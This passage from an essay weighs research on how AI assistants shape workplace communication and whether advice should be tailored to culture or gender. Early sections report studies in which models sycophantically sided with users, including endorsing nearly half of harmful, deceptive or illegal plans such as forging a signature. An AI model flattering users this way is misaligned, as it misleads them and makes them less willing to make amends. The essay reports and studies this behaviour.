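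That figure seems to be a gap in percentage points. For general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The forum's rate for these posts was zero, and a percentage increase from zero can't be calculated. In a third set of requests, the models endorsed 47% of plans that were harmful, deceptive or illegal. One of these users was considering copying a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

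Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined they were in a conflict that the forum had judged to be their fault, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat. Those who got support were less willing to apologise, change their behaviour or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% and 21% in the imagined conflicts and by 10% in the real ones, or half a point on a seven-point scale.

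Participants who received a critical reply were also more likely to apologize or admit fault in their letters to the other person (75%, compared with 50% after a supportive reply). Writing a letter is closer to behavior than giving a rating is, though nobody had to send the letter.

The tone of the reply mattered much less than its position. A warm, human-sounding reply and a neutral, machine-like one had about the same effect on participants' willingness to repair the conflict. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI didn't weaken its effect. Making an assistant sound less warm is therefore unlikely to solve the problem if it still tells users they are right.

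The main weakness in Cheng and colleagues' comparison is that the alternative reply told people they were wrong, so criticism may have encouraged apologies as much as support discouraged them. They left out a neutral reply because people often took neutrality as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did compare a sycophantic AI with a neutral one, with 1,099 people. After one chat about a conflict, those who had talked to the sycophantic AI didn't blame the other person more than those who had talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. Blame isn't the same as willingness to apologise, so both results can be right. The safest conclusion is that people are less willing to make amends when an assistant supports them than when it tells them they are at fault.

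This could matter at work if assistants side with frustrated employees as readily as they did in Cloverleaf's test. An employee who hears that a micromanaging boss is the whole problem may see no reason to admit having missed two deadlines. Confidence coaches usually object to needless apologies, but the people in the imagined conflicts owed an apology by the forum's standards. The effect may be weaker in Japan, where people more readily apologise for things that aren't their fault, but this is a guess because all the participants lived in the United States.

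### One message or a lasting habit

To show that an assistant had taught someone a norm, researchers would have to remove the assistant and check weeks later whether the person still wrote or spoke in the new style. None of these three experiments did that. Several longer studies came closer but measured other things.

In the longest part of their research, Ibrahim and colleagues had people discuss personal problems with GPT-4o 12 times over three weeks. The full study had 1,364 participants, including a group that didn't use AI. People whose AI always supported them rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with a neutral AI. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. Repeated use therefore slightly changed how people felt about their real-life social contact, but the researchers didn't record whether it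 changed how they talked to others.

In the Google DeepMind study *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a model on five consecutive days. The topics included setting boundaries and repairing strained relationships, which call for much the same skills as a difficult talk with a manager. People's views of the AI's competence and usefulness, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly with repeated use, whether or not the model had personal information about them. The study can't show whether anyone became better at setting a boundary, because everyone in it used a model and the outcomes were attitudes to advice and willingness to share information.

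People can act on an AI's advice after the conversation ends. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, gave 2,302 people in the UK a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships said they had followed its advice, though the rate for careers was lower, at 64.8%. These figures probably overstate the AI's influence, because 59.5% of people in a comparison group who had discussed hobbies also said they had followed its advice. Someone can also follow advice to ask for a meeting without changing how they speak in it.

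The software outages in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' call-center study could have shown whether agents kept the tool's style when it was unavailable, but the researchers measured only how long chats took. The messages agents sent during those outages would be useful evidence.

Slight evidence suggests that people can pick up an assistant's habits. *Stop Writing for Me* (2026) describes a tool for actors' journals that asked questions instead of writing text. After losing access to it, the actors gave an average rating of 4.87 out of 7 for how much they recalled its way of asking questions or came up with similar ones. These ratings are self-reported, and asking oneself questions is different from learning to sound assertive. The tool also made the actors do their own writing, while an email assistant usually writes for the user.

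Doing the writing for people may have the opposite effect. In the experiments reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had used AI for arithmetic and reading tasks did worse and gave up more often after losing access than people who had never had it. In Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, Cheng worries that people will lose the skills to handle difficult social situations, though her experiments did not show anyone losing them. Still, someone who hands every awkward email to an assistant could plausibly end up with less practice and no new style.

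Researchers could directly test whether users take on an assistant's style with a simple experiment. They would randomly give employees a hesitant assistant, a self-assured one or none for two months. Before and after, everyone would write a difficult email and act out a conversation with a manager, without help. Raters who didn't know which group each person was in would score both for assertiveness. With about 175 people in each group, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. The conversation is important because a person might learn a few written phrases and still say nothing in meetings.

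### A polished message and the courage to send it

Organisational psychologists use *employee voice* to mean readiness to speak up at work when silence would be safer. The News International's *Study reveals AI can silence employees, not just help them* (2026) argues that better wording doesn't make employees readier to speak up. The article describes an employee who takes months to work up the nerve to challenge a bad decision, has a chatbot smooth the wording, and sends the message 90 seconds later. It cites an experiment in which ChatGPT cut the time spent on writing tasks by 40% and raised quality by 18%, but says that a lack of fluency was never why employees kept quiet.

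The headline goes further than the evidence, because none of the studies in the article, as it describes them, compared how often people speak up with and without a chatbot to help them write. Two surveys of service and hotel workers looked at their awareness of AI and found opposite results. In one, workers who were more aware of AI made fewer suggestions and gave fewer safety warnings, partly because they feared for their jobs. In the other, workers who were more aware of AI spoke up more if they had supportive managers and were keen to learn.

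The argument is partly right. An assistant can't stop a manager from retaliating, and an employee who sends a polished complaint takes much the same risk as one who writes it alone, so sending it still takes courage. But it seems too strong to say that fluency never matters. An engineer working in a second language may be willing to object yet afraid of sounding rude by accident, and a good draft could remove that fear.

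A stronger version of the objection is that people can speak without saying what they mean. Tamme and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns*, studied employees at a consulting firm who filled in a survey and then discussed the same themes with an AI interviewer. In 20% to 41% of the 44 sessions, depending on what counted as a favorable rating, employees gave a favorable rating and later raised a serious concern. Even when they raised concerns, employees softened them and avoided assigning responsibility, and how they protected themselves depended on whether they considered the process legitimate. These employees chose their own words. An assistant that softens an already guarded complaint could make it easier to send but also easier for the manager to miss.

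Polished writing can also make readers doubt the writer. The News International describes a study of 1,100 people in which medium or heavy AI assistance made readers question the sincerity of a message, even though it looked professional. In a survey reported in HR Reporter's *'We're becoming statistically boring'*, 51% of workers (61% among Gen Z) preferred a slightly messy message that a colleague had clearly written to a polished AI one. Nearly half didn't state that preference, and people can't discount a message for using AI if they don't notice. But sincerity matters more in a complaint than in a meeting invitation, so an employee who is complaining may be better off keeping a clumsy sentence that is plainly their own.

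The News International cites a study of 500 American workers in which employee voice improved with how well the organisation listened, not with better AI. A manager who listens will probably also ask the employee to explain the complaint in person. An employee who used the assistant to work out and practise what they wanted to say will be ready for that conversation, but one who only approved the draft may have to find the words for the first time in front of the manager.

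## Whether advice should be fitted to the person asking

An assistant that gives everyone the same advice ignores that people get different reactions when they follow it. But one that adjusts its advice to a user's gender or nationality may be stereotyping that user. Avoiding both problems is hard in pay negotiations, for example, where asking for less may protect a woman from backlash but may also cost her money.

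When the question is about pay, an assistant can partly avoid the dilemma by separating its recommendation from its information about risk. It could suggest the same range to a woman and a man, and tell both what researchers have found about reactions to high requests. The woman could then decide for herself whether to ask for less. This works less well for the tone of an email, because the assistant has to choose some wording.

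### Four policies

Under *uniform advice*, an assistant gives the same answer to the same question, whoever asks. This would rule out the gender gap in salary advice, and outsiders could check whether an assistant complies by changing the name in a prompt and comparing many answers. The main weakness is that a single answer still has to follow somebody's norms. "State your objection plainly" may suit an office in Chicago but cause trouble in one where juniors are supposed to ask first.

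Under *inferred identity*, the assistant guesses the user's gender, culture or class from a name, a dialect or earlier chats, and adjusts its advice to the guess. The best argument for this is that it can help newcomers who don't know what to ask. For example, an engineer who has just moved from Seoul to Seattle may not realise that American managers tend to promote people who speak up, and so may never mention the move.

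But a group average is a poor guide to one person. The gender gap in hedging, for example, is small, so an assistant can't reliably predict from a user's gender how much that user hedges. If the assistant doesn't disclose its guess, the user can't correct it. The reaction to a message also depends heavily on who reads it, and the assistant can't learn anything about the manager from the engineer's name.

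Under *stated needs*, the assistant adjusts only to what the user has said about their goals, the reader and the workplace. Employees already know most of what Brown and Levinson say makes a request delicate: social distance, power and the size of the imposition. If a user mentions being the only woman on her team, the assistant can ask what worries her about that instead of assuming. But users have to know which facts matter and take the trouble to type them, so the engineer from Seoul would get little help.

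Under *a choice of versions*, the assistant writes two or three drafts and explains how different readers might react to each, so the user can see that there is a choice to make. These explanations are predictions and may be wrong, and calling one draft "confident" and another "overly apologetic" steers the user almost as much as offering only one. The drafts may also differ less than they should, because models are worse at some styles. For example, Qwen 3 couldn't write properly curt emails until it had examples.

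### Switching language or naming a country

Fitting advice to a person's inferred identity would work better if models could reliably reproduce the norms of a particular culture. The best-known evidence that they can is *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025).

Researchers measured *social orientation* (whether someone puts personal goals or the group first) and *cognitive style* (whether someone explains events mainly by individuals or by their circumstances). MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025) gives the example of a colleague's mistake. An analytic thinker may hold the colleague responsible, while a holistic thinker may consider workload or unclear instructions. An adviser who thinks analytically might suggest a frank talk with the colleague, while one who thinks holistically might suggest fixing the instructions.

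OpenAI's GPT and the Chinese company Baidu's ERNIE answered each measure 100 times each in English and Chinese. Both models' answers were more group-minded and more attentive to circumstances in Chinese. GPT was also more likely in Chinese to recommend an insurance slogan about "your family's future" over one about "your future".

The researchers then told GPT in English to take the role of a Chinese person, and its answers moved towards those it had given in Chinese. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* therefore recommends such instructions to companies that want to understand customers in another country. Zhang also warns that people in Singapore and Malaysia who use AI in English may absorb American values without noticing. That is plausible, but the experiments tested only the models.

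In *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) doubt that the pattern is general. They tested eight models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and ERNIE 4.5, in four main experiments of 30 to 60 questions each. The language of the prompt made no consistent difference. GPT answered differently in Chinese and English on two tasks, while three of the other American models showed no difference on any task. Nature Human Behaviour declined to publish their comment.

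Sun and Wang's replication also has weaknesses. They didn't have the original questions, so they wrote new ones, and they made the models give reasons for their answers, which may have changed the answers. In the task about explaining behavior, they told models to respond as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. Lu and colleagues had found that this kind of role makes English answers more like Chinese ones, so the instruction may have hidden part of the difference Sun and Wang were looking for. Even so, three of the eight models answered that task differently depending on the language.

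Both groups are probably partly right. Language can change a model's answers, but not reliably enough for a user to get good advice about a Chinese office just by typing in Chinese. Sun and Wang also object to giving models questionnaires designed for people. A model may agree with "I respect decisions made by my group", but it has no group, and its rating doesn't show what it would tell an employee who disagreed with theirs.

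### Eight models and six countries

Developers can name a culture for every user at once with a *system prompt*, an instruction the model receives before the conversation starts. Luther and Brown (*The American Ghost in the Machine*, 2025) tested this method, which they call *cultural prompting*, on eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. Each model answered a 24-question values survey 50 times with no country in the prompt, and 50 times each for China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States.

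The survey yields scores on six dimensions developed by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. Luther and Brown compared these with each country's published scores:

> distance = Σ |model's score − country's score|

The distance is summed over all six dimensions, so a distance of 120 means the model missed by an average of 20 points per dimension. When the prompt named no country, five of the eight models came closest to the United States. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 came closest to Iran, which is a good reason not to assume every model's default is American.

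Naming a country reduced the total distance for seven of the models. DeepSeek V3.1's total for the six countries fell 24%, from 1,037 to 792. (The paper gives 31%, apparently because it divides the drop by 792 rather than 1,037.) Llama 3.1 moved further from the named country in five of six cases. None of the models, including the two Chinese ones, came close to China.

The results for France were the strangest. When the prompt named France, the models' average distance from it on this measure rose from 164 to 186, and all eight models ended up closer to the United States than to France.

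Cultural prompting can also exaggerate differences between countries. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 changed their answers most from country to country, yet neither was among the three models that came closest to the real scores. Luther and Brown think these models adjusted their answers too much. When the prompt named Japan, models' answers were surprisingly strict about following company rules. An assistant with the same tendency might advise a Japanese employee to be more deferential than Japanese colleagues are.

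Even a perfect match would reproduce only a country's average and miss the differences between a new recruit and a department head, or between a bank and a games studio. Fifty random answers from one model are also a poor substitute for 50 people. On ten of the 24 questions, average answers differed by about a point or less across all the models and countries, so a question or two accounted for most of the variation on each dimension.

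The survey didn't include requests for advice, either. A model could match Japan's scores and still write a clumsy email to a manager in Osaka. Won and Hu found that personas and native-language generation can lead to different recommendations.

Some HR advisers nevertheless encourage managers to prompt by nationality. Kim and Fong, writing for SHRM, a professional association for HR staff, suggest asking AI to role-play a difficult conversation with an employee from Brazil that reflects Brazilian norms of warmth and personal connection. This could stop a manager from opening with a list of faults, but it could also lead the manager to make small talk with a Brazilian employee who only wants to know what went wrong. Another of their prompts leaves a blank for the relevant norm, such as deference or indirect feedback, so the manager must already know it. They sensibly recommend that someone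 who knows the culture check the result.

### What developers' rules cover

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and Anthropic's is more detailed about what a user wants from a request. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) tells Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview" and to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". It says, for example, that someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. By the same reasoning, someone who asks for a "more professional" email probably doesn't want to admit fault in it.

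Several passages support fitting advice to the user's stated needs or offering a choice of versions. Claude should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and it may offer several options when a user asks for "a word that means happy". Askell and colleagues also suggest imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message, because Claude's way of responding is more like a policy than a single decision. They use this mainly for potentially dangerous requests, but it fits the analyst too. Among 1,000 analysts who want a blunt email made more professional, some have managers who skim and others have managers who expect deference, so no single rewrite will suit them all.

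The constitution gives less guidance on culture and stereotypes. It lists "equal and fair treatment of all individuals" among the values that Claude should weigh, and its warning against unfounded assumptions about a user concerns age. It says that standards of appropriateness vary between regions and cultures, but in a passage about politics, religion and other divisive subjects. It also raises a concern about AI making people's views more alike, but it sets no default for how direct or apologetic a user's own email should be.

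They do set a default for criticism. Users get very harsh feedback "without diplomatic softening" only if they ask for it. Many people will like that default, but it is still a display rule.

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a chain of command in which models follow applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends this partly on the grounds that "we value human autonomy and intellectual freedom". An earlier OpenAI summary describes the default style as adaptable and "warm, empathetic, and helpful". These principles let a user ask for a colder email, but they don't settle how warm a message to a manager should be if the user doesn't specify.

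Companies that build products on these models can supply some of the missing information. Anthropic lets them adjust many of Claude's defaults, so an employer could tell Claude that its managers want delays reported in one line. The assistant could then follow the local rule without guessing anyone's background. But the employer would also gain some influence over how staff word complaints about it, so employees should be able to see and override such instructions.

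Published rules don't show how a model actually behaves. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to the document, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gender gap in Born and colleagues' audit of salary advice. Outsiders can at least test for such failures. According to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI has released the Spec for anyone to reuse, along with prompts for testing models against it. Researchers could add tests that change only the user's name in a request for a firm email.

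### "You might consider" is a style too

To avoid imposing a norm, an assistant may soften its advice, writing "You might consider raising this with your manager" instead of "Tell your manager today." This leaves the decision to the user. Some users may appreciate that freedom, but others may think the assistant doesn't know the answer or is withholding it.

In research on advice between people, Goyal and Savani (2026) report in *What to Consider Before Giving Advice on a Global Team* that employees from the United States, China and India can take the same advice very differently, and that this can damage trust. An adviser therefore can't avoid the problem by choosing the mildest wording.

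The psychologist Igor Grossmann still sees a point in giving advice but thinks it should be framed carefully. In Nautilus' *Can I Give You Some Advice*, he suggests introducing other people's views as things the listener "may consider". This could suit someone who wants to reach their own decision, but someone who has asked an expert for an answer might find it evasive. For that person, an assistant could state its recommendation plainly and then give the reasons someone might reject it.

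The timing of advice may matter in more than one culture. In Feng's *When Should Advice Be Given?*, 572 people in the United States and 540 in mainland China read about a friend giving them advice. Both groups thought the advice was better, and were more likely to follow it, when the friend first offered emotional support and discussed the problem. The scenario was imaginary and the adviser was a friend, so the result may not apply to a chatbot. But it supports asking about the problem before recommending anything, which an assistant can do without guessing where the user comes from.

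### The analyst's message under each policy

Suppose the junior analyst who can't meet Friday's deadline is called Yuki Tanaka. Tanaka pastes the blunt version of the message into an assistant and asks for something more professional. The four policies might produce these invented results:

| Policy | What the assistant goes by | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform advice | The draft alone | "The data won't be clean until Monday, so I can send the report on Wednesday instead of Friday. Please let me know if that causes problems." |
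| Inferred identity | A Japanese name | "I'm very sorry for the inconvenience. As the data won't be clean until Monday, might I have until Wednesday?" |
| Stated needs | Tanaka's remark that the manager skims emails and wants early warnings | "The report will be ready on Wednesday, not Friday. The data won't be clean until Monday." |
| A choice of versions | The draft, with two possible kinds of manager in mind | "I'll need until Wednesday, because the data won't be clean until Monday." *Quick to read, but it may seem to take the decision away from the manager.* Or: "The data won't be clean until Monday. Could we move the report to Wednesday?" *Leaves the decision to the manager, who may say no.* |

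The uniform version would probably be good enough for most managers. It is polite and clear, and a reader who dislikes it is unlikely to hold it against Tanaka for long. For a routine email, the other policies may not be worth the extra effort.

The version based on the name is the riskiest. Tanaka may have grown up in Chicago, and even if Tanaka grew up in Osaka, the manager may be an American who reads the apology as an admission of blame. If the manager is Japanese and expects an apology, the guess works only by luck, because the assistant knew nothing about the manager.

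The version based on the manager's habits fits best, but the assistant can write it only if Tanaka has mentioned them. Otherwise, the assistant could just ask whether Tanaka had promised the report for Friday, which takes one word to answer and is more useful than asking about nationality. If Tanaka had, a short apology is probably appropriate in many offices; if not, Tanaka can decide whether to include one.

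The two drafts with comments help Tanaka most when he or she doesn't know the manager well. The comments describe what a manager might expect, so they apply equally in Chicago and Osaka. If the assistant had labelled the drafts "American" and "Japanese", Tanaka would have had to choose between them by nationality rather than by how each one makes the request.

Whichever policy an assistant follows, it should not misrepresent the facts. An assistant that assumed Tanaka was eager to please might offer the report by Tuesday to spare the manager some annoyance. But the data won't be clean until Monday and the report takes two days after that, so Tanaka would miss the new deadline too.
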